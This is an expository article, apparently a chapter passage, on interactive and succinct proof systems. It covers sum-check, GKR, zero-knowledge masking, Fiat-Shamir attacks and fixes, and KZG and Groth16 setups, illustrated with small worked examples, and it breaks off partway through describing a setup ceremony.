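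A graph has no three-colouring exactly when a certain formula has no satisfying assignments. The sum-check protocol can therefore prove that a graph has no three-colouring, using one round for each variable in the formula. An interactive proof of this almost certainly needs more than two messages.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to formulas that alternate between "there is" and "for all", replacing some of the sums over 0 and 1 with products. Each product doubles the degree of the polynomial, so the protocol needs extra steps to reduce it. Deciding whether such formulas are true is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, so all of these problems have interactive proofs. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can find the prover's best strategy by going through all possible conversations one at a time, so it can solve every problem that has an interactive proof.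 This equivalence is the theorem IP = PSPACE.

### A prover that can do its job

In these protocols the honest prover needs exponential time, which no real prover has. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives a protocol for computations that are feasible but too demanding for the verifier. One of its examples is SETI@home, in which volunteers searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A dishonest volunteer could report finding nothing in a recording without having searched it. In the protocol, usually called GKR, the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the computation, and soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

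GKR arranges the circuit in layers and works backwards from the output, whereas earlier protocols turned the whole computation into one large algebraic expression. The sum-check example is a small case of this. Suppose four gates with the values 3, 3, 4 and 6 feed two addition gates with the values 6 and 10, which feed a last addition gate with the value 16. The prover's first message, 4X + 6, is the multilinear extension of the middle layer, and g is that of the first layer. The verifier reduced a claim about the output to a claim about the middle layer at the point 5, and then to a claim about the first layer at (5,7), without having to add up the four numbers.

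General circuits also have multiplications and irregular wiring. Let Vᵢ be the multilinear extension of the values in layer i, counted from the output. The protocol uses the equation

Vᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z,b,c) · (Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z,b,c) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) · Vᵢ₊₁(c) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in the next layer. The polynomial addᵢ is the extension of a table that contains 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise, and multᵢ does the same for multiplication. The prover and verifier run sum-check on this sum. It leaves the verifier with claims about Vᵢ₊₁ at two random points, which would grow to a million claims after 20 layers. To prevent this, the prover sends the values of Vᵢ₊₁ along the line through the two points as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks it against both claims and continues with a single random point on the line.

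The verifier knows the input, so it can compute the extension at the input layer itself. It also needs the values of the wiring polynomials at random points. If the circuit has a short description, the verifier can have the prover compute these values and prove them with the same kind of protocol. For a circuit of size S and depth d with n inputs, the verifier's time is n times a polynomial in d and log S. This is a large saving for computations that parallelise well and have shallow circuits, but not for a long chain of steps that each depend on the previous one. In practice, a hash usually generates the challenges in place of the verifier, and this change has made some versions of GKR vulnerable to an attack that does not work on the interactive protocol.

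### Succinct arguments

A plain GKR proof has no secret, because the verifier must know the whole input to do the last check. Suppose the circuit checks a secret witness w for a public statement x. The prover could send w, but this would reveal it, and w might be very long. ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardise zero-knowledge proofs, points out that sum-check proofs for NP statements are not sublinear in the length of the witness, and that there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can be. Arguments can have sublinear length.

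An argument is succinct if it is much shorter than the witness and checking it is much faster than redoing the computation. A succinct argument that is also a single message and shows that the prover knows the witness is called a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). The remaining component is a polynomial commitment, a short value that binds the prover to one polynomial of low degree. The prover can later reveal the polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses, with a short proof that the value is correct.

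This turns GKR into a succinct argument for statements with a secret:

1. The prover commits to W, the multilinear extension of the witness.
2. The prover and verifier run GKR on the circuit that checks w against x. This leaves a claim about the extension of the input at a random point (r₀, r).
3. If x and w each fill half of the input, the extension's value there is (1 − r₀)·X(r) + r₀·W(r), where X is the extension of x. The verifier computes X(r), the prover reveals W(r) with a proof, and the verifier checks the claim.

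Pedersen commitments show why this is possible. Suppose the witness is 3, 3, 4, 6, so W is g. Then W(5,7) is 24 × 3 − 28 × 3 − 30 × 4 + 35 × 6 = 78, and the four weights depend only on the point (5,7). In a group of order 101, the prover can commit to each number separately. The verifier raises the commitments to the powers 24, −28, −30 and 35 and multiplies the results, which gives a commitment to 78 that the prover can open. This scheme isn't succinct, because it needs one commitment for each number in the witness. Better schemes, such as KZG and FRI, compress the commitments. KZG uses pairings on elliptic curves and a trusted setup, and FRI uses hash functions.

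The prover can also commit to the values of all the variables in a list of rank-1 constraints and run sum-check on the constraints directly. This works equally well for deep circuits, but the prover has to commit to every intermediate value, whereas with GKR it commits only to the witness.

### What a transcript leaks

Even if the commitment hides the witness, the sum-check messages reveal information about it. In the example, the verifier learns from the message 4X + 6 that the first two secret numbers add up to 6 and the last two to 10. The message 10Y + 8 gives another equation. Exactly 101 lists fit all these messages, one for each element of the field. If the verifier knows that the secret numbers are digits from 0 to 9, the only possible list is 3, 3, 4, 6. A dishonest verifier could also send 0 instead of a random first challenge. The second message would then be g(0, Y), which gives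 the first two numbers directly.

Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner point out in *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) that such partial sums are in general as hard to compute as any problem in #P, the class of problems that count witnesses. By the reasoning of *Spatial Isolation Implies Zero Knowledge Even in a Quantum World* (2018), plain sum-check can be zero-knowledge only if every problem in #P is easy.

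One fix is the general method of Ben-Or and his co-authors, which replaces the prover's messages with commitments. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used this to obtain zero-knowledge proofs whose length is roughly proportional to the witness, assuming only one-way functions and a checking circuit of low depth. Chiesa and colleagues object that the general method adds a lot of computation and destroys the algebraic structure that makes sum-check efficient. The alternative is to hide the polynomial behind a random one:

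1. The prover picks a random polynomial R of the same form as g, say 20xy + 50x + 9y + 34. It commits to R and sends its sum over the four positions, which is 72 modulo 101.
2. The verifier sends a random nonzero number ρ, say 3.
3. They run sum-check on 3g + R, whose sum should be 3 × 16 + 72 = 120, or 19. With the challenges 5 and 7 as before, the messages are 31X + 95 and 38Y + 5, and the final value is 69.
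4. The prover reveals that R(5,7) is 37. The verifier computes (69 − 37)/3, which is 78, and checks it against g(5,7).

Since R is random, 3g + R is equally likely to be any polynomial of this form, whatever g is. A simulator that knows only the sum 16 and the value g(5,7) can therefore produce the same messages. The verifier has to choose ρ after the prover has fixed R and its sum. Otherwise, a prover that claimed 17 could understate the sum of R by 3 to make up the difference. If the prover has to guess ρ, this cheat works for only one of the 100 possible values. *zkComposer* (2026), which describes a proof system for machine-learning models, uses the same technique, except that the random factor multiplies the mask.

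The value g(5,7) = 78 still depends on the witness. To hide it, the prover can add s·x(x − 1) to g for a random s. This changes none of the four numbers in the list, but it adds 20s at the point (5,7), so the revealed value is uniformly random. The method fails if the first challenge is 0 or 1, in which case the prover can refuse to continue. In GKR, the prover also has to randomise the extensions of the intermediate layers, because each round reveals some of their values.

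Commitments that rely on cryptographic assumptions can hide R. Chiesa and colleagues wanted perfect zero knowledge without such assumptions. Interactive proofs can't provide that for problems this hard, so their prover begins by sending a long table, of which the verifier reads only a few entries. The table contains a second random polynomial whose partial sums are the values of R. Computing even one value of R from the table takes exponentially many queries, so the verifier learns only the one value that the prover reveals. If the table contained R itself, a dishonest verifier could read it at many points and learn g at each one.

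For a computation without a secret, the usual definition of zero knowledge guarantees little, because a polynomial-time simulator could just run the honest prover. Chiesa and colleagues instead compare the simulator's running time with the verifier's, and show that the view of a verifier that runs for T steps can be simulated in about T³ steps. A verifier that runs for n² steps therefore learns nothing it couldn't have computed in about n⁶ steps, which is a meaningful guarantee if the circuit has n⁸ gates.

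### Succinct but not zero-knowledge

Succinctness and zero knowledge are separate properties. The three-colouring protocol is zero-knowledge but far from succinct. GKR with a polynomial commitment but no masks is succinct, but its transcript can reveal parts of the witness. *zkComposer* lists zero knowledge as a requirement in its definition of a zk-SNARK, alongside completeness and knowledge soundness.

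The name "ZK" often blurs the distinction between a proof that is succinct and one that hides its inputs. ZK rollups, for example, process batches of blockchain transactions and publish a succinct proof that they did so correctly. The transactions are usually public, so the proof has nothing to hide, and some systems leave out the masks to save computation. This is harmless unless someone uses the same software with a secret input. A proof that is short compared with the computation can still be long enough to reveal a secret, since many succinct proofs are thousands of times longer than a 32-byte cryptographic key. Ordinary testing won't find the problem, because a proof without masks still passes verification and false statements still fail.

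## Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash function

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who asked the questions. On a blockchain, thousands of computers have to check the same proof at different times, and the prover can't answer questions from each of them. Publishing the record of one exchange doesn't help because, as the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in his blog Cryptography Engineering, the verifier could have told the prover the challenges in advance. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover compute the challenges itself by hashing its own messages. Most succinct arguments in use today rely on this Fiat-Shamir transform.

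### A proof in one message

For example, in Schnorr's protocol, suppose Alice's secret exponent is 7 and her public value is 2^7 = 13 in the group of powers of 2 modulo 23.

1. Alice picks the nonce 4 and computes the commitment 2⁴ = 16.
2. She computes the challenge as H(2, 13, 16), where H is a hash function with outputs from 0 to 10. Suppose the result is 3.
3. She computes the response 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11, and publishes the proof (16, 3).

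Anyone can recompute the hash and run Bob's usual check. Alice can't pick a convenient challenge first, because any change to the commitment gives her a new, unpredictable challenge. If she includes a message in the hash input, the proof becomes a digital signature on that message.

When a protocol has many rounds, each challenge is a hash of everything before it. In the sum-check example, the first challenge is the hash of the polynomial g, the claimed sum 16 and the prover's first message, 4X + 6. The second is the hash of those inputs and the prover's second message, 10Y + 8. The transform works only for public-coin protocols, so it can't replace the secret coin in the shuffling protocol for graphs.

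### The random oracle

A random oracle is an imaginary hash function that returns fresh random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever that input is repeated. Anyone can query it, but it has no short description. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure with a random oracle, then use a real function such as SHA-256 and assume that the security carries over.

Suppose a cheating prover wants to prove a false statement using a three-move proof with soundness error ε. For each commitment it tries, the oracle returns a random challenge, which the prover can answer with probability at most ε. After q tries, its chance of success is at most about qε. The factor q matters because the prover can now make its tries in private. An error of 2⁻⁴⁰ may be fine for a login, where the verifier sees every wrong guess, but a graphics card can compute 2⁴⁰ hashes in minutes.

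For Schnorr's protocol, the verifier also wants to know that Alice knows her secret, which requires an extractor. The forking lemma, which David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern introduced in 1996, supplies one. The extractor runs the forger and answers its questions to the oracle. Suppose the forger outputs a valid proof whose challenge was the 17th answer. The extractor runs the forger again with the same coin tosses and the same first 16 answers, but gives new random answers from the 17th on. The forger asks the same 17th question, which contains the same commitment, and gets a different challenge. If it completes a proof with that challenge too, the extractor has two responses to one commitment and can compute the secret.

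The second run may fail, or the forger may base its proof on the answer to a different query. If the forger succeeds with probability ε and makes q queries, both runs succeed with the same query with probability about ε²/q. A forger that always succeeds after 2⁷⁰ steps and 2⁶⁰ queries could be used to compute discrete logarithms in about 2¹³⁰ steps. The best known attack on Curve25519 takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, so the lemma doesn't rule out such a forger on that curve. In practice, people trust these signatures because nobody has found a better attack than computing the discrete logarithm.

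### Weak rounds

Protocols with many rounds can lose much more security. Suppose a cheating prover claims that a graph with fifteen edges has a three-colouring when it doesn't, and uses a colouring that fails on only one edge. Against a live verifier, it survives 402 successive rounds with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. With a hash, it can compute which edge it must open in the first round and, if that is the faulty edge, make new commitments and try again. Once it gets a different edge, it moves on to the second round. Each round takes 15/14 tries on average, so the whole forgery takes about 431 tries.

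If a cheating prover must send all 402 sets of commitments before a single hash determines all the edges, it needs about 2⁴⁰ tries to forge a proof. Reducing the soundness error to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes 1,286 parallel copies. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov list the loss of security in multi-round protocols among the design errors that lead to forged proofs.

Sum-check doesn't have this weakness when the field is large. A false claim becomes true only if a challenge lands on one of a few points, so cheating in any round takes about |F|/d tries, where |F| is the size of the field and d is the degree of that round's polynomial. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, note that the transform needs this property, called round-by-round soundness. Extraction is also harder with many rounds, because the extractor must rewind at several of them. Thomas Attema, Serge Fehr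 and Michael Klooß proved in 2022 that the loss is still only about a factor of q for a large class of protocols that generalise sigma protocols.

### What happens to deniability

In the random oracle model, a simulator can produce Alice's proofs without her secret. It makes up a conversation the way an honest Bob could, such as the one with commitment 4, challenge 2 and response 5, then sets the oracle's answer for that commitment to 2. This works against every verifier, since the verifier no longer chooses anything. Goldreich and Oren's bound on one-message proofs doesn't apply, because the simulator controls the oracle.

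Bob can't choose the outputs of SHA-256, so he could not have made the proof (16, 3) himself. If he shows it to others, they learn that someone who knew the secret took part. Rafael Pass examined this loss of deniability in 2003. Alice can keep her proof deniable by using Damgård's method to prove that she knows either her own secret or Bob's.

### Leaving the statement out of the hash

The simplest mistake is to hash the commitment but not the statement. Cryptographers call this the weak Fiat-Shamir transform, and the version that hashes both the strong one. Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024), in *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, use Schnorr's protocol to show how to forge a proof when the challenge is H(a) instead of H(g, h, a):

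1. The forger picks an element of the group at random, say 12, without knowing its logarithm. Suppose H(12) = 3.
2. They pick any response, say 5.
3. They look for a public value h that passes the check 2⁵ = 12 × h³. Since 2⁵ leaves 9 and 9/12 is 18, h³ must be 18. Taking a cube root in this group means raising to the 4th power, because 3 × 4 leaves 1 modulo 11. So h = 18⁴, which is 4.

The pair (12, 5) now passes as proof that the forger knows the logarithm of 4, though in a large group they would not know it. They can't impersonate Alice this way, because her public value is already fixed and the attack produces a value that the forger can't choose. The attack matters when the prover chooses the statement, as when a voter submits an encrypted vote with a proof that it is valid. David Bernhard, Olivier Pereira and Bogdan Warinschi found the mistake in the Helios voting system in 2012 and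 showed that malicious participants could tamper with the results of some elections.

Newer proof systems give the forger more control. PLONK is a popular SNARK whose verifier checks an equation that contains a weighted sum of the public inputs. If the hash omits these inputs, the forger can make up a proof, compute the challenges and then solve the equation for the inputs. As Dao and colleagues point out, the forger can choose all but one of the inputs freely.

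Sum-check is just as easy to attack if the hash omits the claimed sum. Many implementations save space by having the prover send only the constant term of each line, since the verifier can work out the slope from the current claim. Suppose a forger picks the constant terms 50 and 20, and the hash returns the challenges 2 and 3. For a claimed sum S, the first line is 50 + (S − 100)X, which gives 2S − 150 at X = 2. The second is 20 + (2S − 190)Y, which gives 6S − 550 at Y = 3. The verifier checks that this equals g(2,3) = 17, which is true in the field of 101 elements when S = 44. The forger can therefore claim that the values 3, 3, 4 and 6 add up to 44, and the verifier will accept the proof.

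Such errors are common. *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in April 2022, reported insecure hashing in seven code repositories, including Dusk Network's PLONK, Iden3's SnarkJS and ConsenSys's gnark. The original Bulletproofs paper had recommended an insecure way to compute the challenges, an error that has since been corrected. Dao and colleagues surveyed more than 75 implementations and found 36 weak ones across 12 proof systems. In two blockchain protocols, an attacker could have created unlimited currency.

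In 2026 the security firm OtterSec, in *Unfaithful Claims*, reported the same kind of bug in six more systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Most of these are zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. In Jolt, the hash left out the claimed values of several sum-checks, so a forger could solve for them much as in the example above. OtterSec's attacks could forge a proof that someone had found a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. Four of the teams fixed the bug within a week of the report, while Expander took about three months and Ceno about four.

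The fix is one or two lines of code. Trail of Bits' rule is to hash all the public values in the statement and all the public values computed during the proof. OtterSec suggests several reasons why people still get it wrong. Papers usually describe the interactive protocol and mention the hash in passing. The code has many modules, and each module's developer may assume that another module hashes a given value. Hashing also takes time, so developers look for values to leave out. Tests rarely catch the error because they run an honest prover. One defence is to have the software add every message to the hash automatically when the prover sends it, but this can miss the public statement if it reaches the verifier separately, as happened in Binius64.

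### Warnings that seemed contrived

Even an implementation that hashes everything relies on the assumption that a real hash function is as good as a random oracle. In 1998, Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that this assumption can fail for every possible hash function by constructing schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function in its place. One way is to take a secure signature scheme and have the signer reveal the secret key to anyone who submits a short program that correctly predicts the oracle's output. An attacker can get the key by submitting the code of the real hash function, whereas no such program exists for a random oracle.

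Barak's public-coin protocol for zero knowledge has the same weakness. If the verifier's random string is a hash of the prover's commitment, a cheating prover can commit to the program of the hash function, which predicts the string. In 2003, Goldwasser and Yael Kalai constructed a three-message identification protocol that is secure when run interactively but whose signatures can be forged whichever hash function is used.

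Arnon and Yogev use a toy protocol to explain these attacks. The prover commits to a witness w for a circuit C, receives a random challenge ρ, and then reveals C and w. The verifier accepts if C(w) is either the claimed output or ρ with a 0 in front. The second condition is harmless when the verifier chooses ρ at random, because nobody can guess ρ in advance. But when a hash function generates ρ, the prover can meet that condition with a circuit that computes ρ. Most practitioners ignored such examples because a protocol designer would have no reason to include the second condition.

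However, the security proofs in the random oracle model don't cover an important use, recursive proofs. Many systems prove that a program checked another proof, so that one short proof can stand for a long chain of them. The program must contain the hash function's code, but a random oracle has no code. Green therefore argues that recursive proofs have no proof of security in that model.

### A circuit that computes its own challenge

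*How to Prove False Statements*, by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), attacks a standard protocol that was not designed to fail. The protocol combines GKR, which checks a layered circuit from the output back to the input, with a polynomial commitment to the witness. The verifier holds a short digest of the circuit C. The prover sends a commitment to the witness w and a claimed output y. The first challenge r is a hash of the digest, y and the commitment. The verifier evaluates the multilinear extension of y at r, and the rest of the protocol checks that this value is correct.

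A false output normally fails because its extension differs from the true one at almost every point. The attack uses a circuit whose true output agrees with a false one at exactly the point the hash will choose. Call the circuit C\*. Given w, it does the following:

1. It treats w as the digest of a circuit.
2. It computes the commitment to w.
3. It hashes the digest, the output (0, 0) and this commitment, and calls the result γ.
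4. It outputs the two numbers γ and γ − 1.

The two outputs always differ by 1, so no witness gives (0, 0). The forger claims that one does, and uses the digest of C\* as w. The circuit then hashes exactly what the verifier hashes, so γ equals r. Suppose r is 37 in the field of 101 elements. The true output is (37, 36), and its extension is the line 37 − X, which is 0 at X = 37. The extension of the claimed output (0, 0) is 0 everywhere. The two extensions therefore agree at X = 37, the only point the verifier checks, and the forger can complete the proof honestly from there.

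The circuit can't contain its own digest, because adding it would change the digest, so the forger supplies the digest as the witness instead. In the interactive protocol the same trick would almost always fail, because the verifier chooses r after the forger has fixed the witness.

The output of such an odd circuit would matter to few people, but Khovratovich and colleagues extend the attack to any useful circuit. Suppose C has one output, and the forger wants to prove a false output y\* for some public input. The forger builds a circuit that runs C to get the true output y, computes a number γ, and passes γ, γ − 1, y and y\* to a final selector. The selector takes inputs a, b, c and d and returns (a − b)(c − d) + d. Since a − b is always 1, it returns y, so the new circuit gives the same result as C for every input.

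If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the selector would return y\*. The forger pretends they are and runs GKR honestly for the selector on these fake inputs. This leaves a claim about their multilinear extension at a random point (z₁, z₂). At this point, the extensions of the fake and real inputs differ by (γ − z₁)(1 − z₂), up to sign, so they agree if γ = z₁. The circuit ensures this by simulating the conversation about the selector, including the hashes, and using the first coordinate of the resulting point as γ. As before, the witness is the circuit's own digest. Since the two extensions agree at this point, the forger can switch to the real values and finish honestly.

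Testing the circuit can't expose the backdoor, since the circuit computes the right answer every time. A security proof for GKR with a real hash function would therefore have to depend on how the circuit is built, not just on the function it computes.

### When the attack works

The circuit must be deep enough to compute the hash and the commitment, which are both shallow in many practical systems. The prover must also commit only to the witness, as in GKR. If it committed to every intermediate value, the commitment would include γ, and the circuit would have to predict a hash that depends on γ.

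In the basic version, the attacker chooses the circuit after the hash function is public, so this is an attack on adaptive soundness. Khovratovich and colleagues also describe attacks on circuits that someone else chose before the hash function was fixed. One such circuit runs any program supplied as part of the witness. The attacker supplies a program that can reproduce its own code and so compute the commitment to itself and the resulting challenge. These attacks need a very deep circuit or further assumptions about the commitment scheme.

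Khovratovich and colleagues suggest using a deeper hash function, or limiting the depth of the circuits by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. They don't know whether such systems are secure. Arnon and Yogev call the restriction on circuits highly impractical, because hash functions are meant to be fast and proof systems are meant to handle large circuits. Polyhedra, which develops the GKR-based prover Expander, applied mitigations. OtterSec later reported a separate bug in Expander.

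People disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but its situations "still highly contrived", and doesn't expect it to lead to real-world attacks. In the first part of *How to prove false statements*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, Green calls the attack real but wildly contrived, yet worries about recursive proofs. In a 2025 conference talk on flaws in proof systems, Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues listed it under theoretical attacks with implications in practice, and weak Fiat-Shamir under vulnerabilities encountered in practice.

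The risk depends mainly on who writes the circuit. If users have reviewed the circuit, an attacker needs to get strange code past them, although a hash function is not suspicious in a recursive proof. If a platform accepts programs from anyone, the attacker can submit one. Schneier's argument is much stronger for reviewed circuits than for these open platforms.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) extended the attack beyond GKR to systems in which a program generates the list of rank-1 constraints to prove. If the first challenge is a hash of the program but not of the constraints it generates, an attacker who controls the program may be able to prepare a convincing transcript first and then have the program produce constraints that fit it. This affects variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, if the process that generates the constraints can do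 enough computation. Fenzi also proves that when the generated constraints are hashed, the system is secure if the proof system for ordinary constraints is. This removes the new weakness, but the older question of whether a real hash is good enough remains.

### Making the hash harder to compute

Arnon and Yogev propose a version of the transform designed to keep a circuit from computing its own challenge. The prover hashes the statement and its first message to get a puzzle, solves it, and hashes the solution along with everything else to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the whole circuit can do, but checking a solution is quick, so the verifier's work hardly changes.

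The attacker can't solve the puzzle beforehand and give the circuit the solution as part of the witness, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to the witness. Adding the solution would change the puzzle. Bitcoin's puzzles wouldn't be good enough, because a lucky guess can solve one immediately. Arnon and Yogev need a puzzle for which any shortcut has only a negligible probability of working.

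They prove that their transform is secure in a model where circuits can also query the random oracle. The usual transform fails in this model because the known attacks work there too. But the proof covers only three-message protocols, and GKR has many rounds. An attack could also still exploit the internal structure of a real hash function.

### Hash functions with a proof

For some protocols, cryptographers can avoid random oracles. In a sigma protocol, a prover with a false statement can answer at most one challenge, f(a), for each commitment a, because answers to two would yield a witness. To cheat, the prover must find an a whose hash is f(a). A hash function is correlation-intractable for f if nobody can feasibly find such an a. No function can have this property for every relation between inputs and outputs, since the function's own code defines a relation for which it fails, so cryptographers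 aim to achieve it for the relations that matter in a particular protocol.

Canetti and several co-authors published such a construction in 2019. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone run an encrypted program and obtain an encrypted result without learning either. The hash function's public key contains an encrypted program, and the hash of a is the encrypted result of running that program on a. In normal use, the program does nothing useful.

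For the security proof, we replace the useless program with one that computes f(a), decrypts it as if it were an encrypted result, and returns something different. The hash of a now decrypts to a different value than f(a) does, so the two can't be equal for any a. An attacker who could find a match with the useless program could therefore tell the two encrypted programs apart, which the encryption should prevent. The replacement program contains the decryption key, so the argument needs an extra assumption about encrypting a key under itself. Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian removed this assumption the same year. Their hash function needs only the hardness of learning with errors, a problem about lattices, and gives non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP.

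These proofs need commitments that a secret key can open, so that f(a) is easy to compute in the security proof, though nobody holds that key in normal use. Parallel copies of a protocol with one-bit challenges fit the method well, since a false statement has only one bad string of challenges. Three-colouring is harder, because a cheating prover may be able to answer fourteen of the fifteen edges in each copy. Holmgren and colleagues' hash function, which they used to show that the parallel protocol is not zero-knowledge, solves this problem. In the non-interactive version, the simulator achieves zero knowledge by choosing the hash function's public key so that its commitments hash to the challenge it has prepared for. The prover and verifier must therefore share a key that neither has chosen to suit itself.

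In 2021, Ruta Jawale, Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang proved that similar methods work for GKR when there is no secret input, assuming that learning with errors is hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. These methods don't extend to the protocol that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked, because its commitment is shorter than the witness. Many witnesses therefore share each commitment, so the commitment alone doesn't determine a bad challenge.

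Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs had found a more general obstacle in 2011. The usual kind of security proof, which turns any successful attacker into an algorithm that breaks a falsifiable assumption, can't establish adaptive soundness for succinct non-interactive arguments for all of NP. Designers of deployed systems still use fast hash functions such as SHA-256 and assume that the random oracle proofs apply to them.

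## Shared reference strings and the ceremonies that generate them

A hash function can replace the verifier's questions, but many of the shortest proofs also depend on a string published before any proof is made. If prover and verifier share nothing beforehand, one-message zero-knowledge proofs exist only for easy problems. In 1988 Manuel Blum, Paul Feldman and Silvio Micali showed that a random string is enough to overcome this limit, as long as both parties can see it and neither chose it.

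The either-or method of Feige, Lapidot and Shamir, which Ilango's proofs also use, needs a public random string σ of, say, 256 bits and a pseudorandom generator that turns 128-bit seeds into strings of that length. To prove a statement x, the prover sends a one-message witness-indistinguishable proof that either x is true or σ is an output of the generator. A random string is almost never an output of the generator, so the proof establishes x.

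Unlike a cheating prover, the simulator may produce σ itself. It picks a seed, publishes the generator's output as σ and uses the seed as its witness. No efficient algorithm can distinguish this σ from a random one, or the resulting proof from a real one. The seed is a simulation trapdoor, a secret about σ that lets its holder produce an accepting proof of any statement, even a false one.

An attacker who chooses the string can do what the simulator does, and then prove false statements. *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* recounts a theorem, which Fuchsbauer proved with Mihir Bellare and Alessandra Scafuro, that a zero-knowledge proof system for hard problems can't stay sound against an attacker who picks the string. So somebody has to generate the string in a way that others can trust.

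### Random strings and structured strings

Generating a reference string that people can trust is easy if the string only has to look random. Everyone can agree to use the digits of π or the SHA-256 hash of a fixed phrase, which leaves hardly any room to hide a trapdoor. Such strings are called common random strings.

The shortest proofs need a structured reference string. It contains random-looking group elements such as g, g^τ and g^(τ²), whose exponents are successive powers of a secret random number τ. Fuchsbauer notes that nobody knows how to produce such a sequence without knowing τ. Whoever runs the setup therefore holds a trapdoor, at least briefly, and has to destroy it. Practitioners call τ and the other setup secrets "toxic waste".

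### Committing to a polynomial with powers of a secret

Pairings make structured strings useful. A pairing e takes two group elements and returns an element of another group, with e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)ᵃᵇ. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ in the groups that cryptographers use, but anyone can check whether an element h equals gᵃᵇ by testing whether e(h, g) = e(gᵃ, gᵇ). A pairing can multiply hidden exponents only once, because its result is in a different group.

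In 2010, Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg's *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* turned this into the polynomial commitment now called KZG. An example can use the powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents counted modulo 11. This group is small enough for us to look up the exponents, but in a real group Bob would need the pairing.

1. The setup picks τ = 5 and publishes 2, 2⁵ = 9 and 2²⁵ = 8. It then destroys τ.
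2. Alice commits to φ(X) = X² + 3X + 1 by combining the published elements with the coefficients as exponents. She gets 8 × 9³ × 2, which leaves 3. This is 2^φ(τ), since φ(5) = 41 leaves 8 and 2⁸ leaves 3.
3. Bob asks for the value at 1, and Alice answers 5. Since φ(X) − 5 is 0 at X = 1, it is divisible by X − 1, and the quotient is X + 4. Alice sends a commitment to the quotient, 9 × 2⁴, which leaves 6.
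4. Bob checks that φ(τ) = (τ + 4)(τ − 1) + 5. The exponents are 8 on the left and 9 × 4 + 5 = 41 on the right, which also leaves 8. In a real group, he would check that e(C, g) = e(W, g^τ/g) · e(g, g)⁵, where C is Alice's commitment and W is the commitment to the quotient.

If Alice claimed the value 7, X − 1 would not divide φ(X) − 7, so there would be no quotient to commit to. Suppose she still found an element W′ that passes the check for 7. Then the exponents of W and W′ would differ by 2/(τ − 1), so the square root of W/W′ would be g raised to the power 1/(τ − 1). Kate and colleagues assume that nobody can compute such an element from the published powers, an assumption called strong Diffie–Hellman.

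Someone who kept τ can easily compute a false proof. To open Alice's commitment to 7, they need an exponent w with 8 = w × 4 + 7. Since 1/4 is 3 modulo 11, w is 3, and the false proof is 2³ = 8. They don't need to know φ, so they can open anyone's commitment to any value. In a SNARK that uses KZG, they could prove any statement.

The commitment to a polynomial and the proof of its value at a point are each a single group element, whatever the polynomial's degree. But the string needs an element for every power up to the highest degree anyone will use. To commit to a list of numbers, the prover can commit to a polynomial whose values at agreed points are those numbers.

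### Three group elements

*On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) reduced a proof to three group elements with a system now called Groth16, which is among the most widely used SNARKs. On a common curve, a proof takes 128 bytes. The verifier needs three pairings, while the earlier system Pinocchio needed eight elements and eleven pairings. Systems that produce long proofs often wrap them in a Groth16 proof, as Google did for its proof about a secret quantum circuit. Groth also proved that one element can't be enough in systems of this kind, but whether two could be enough was an open question.

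The verifier receives the elements A, B and C and checks

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(vkₓ, γ) · e(C, δ).

The elements α, β, γ and δ come from the setup, and the verifier computes vkₓ from the public inputs. In the exponents, the verification equation is ab = αβ + xγ + cδ. The products on the left come from the prover's variables, and C contains a correction that exists only if those variables satisfy all the rank-1 constraints.

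The elements γ and δ keep the public inputs separate from the witness. The string contains an element for each variable of the circuit. The setup divides the exponents of the elements for public variables by γ and those for secret variables by δ, and the pairings with γ and δ undo the division. If a prover puts a public element into C to cancel part of vkₓ, the pairing multiplies its exponent by δ although the setup divided it by γ, and the leftover factor δ/γ prevents the cancellation.

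Someone who knows the setup's secrets can make a valid proof without the witness. Suppose the exponents α, β, γ and δ are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and x is 6. They can pick any a and b, say 3 and 7, and solve 21 = 6 + 24 + 5c modulo 11 to get c = 7. Groth's simulator works the same way, picking a and b at random. Real proofs also have random a and b, so the simulated proofs have exactly the same distribution and the zero knowledge is perfect.

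Groth proved soundness only against attackers who combine group elements using the group operations and pairings. He justified this restriction partly with Gentry and Wichs's theorem about succinct arguments.

### How a ceremony works

To avoid trusting a single person with τ, projects have many people generate the string together. Suppose the string so far is 2, 9, 8, which belongs to τ = 5. The next participant does the following:

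1. They pick a secret p, say 3, and raise the second element to the power p and the third to the power p². The result is 2, 16, 9, which belongs to τ = 15, or 4.
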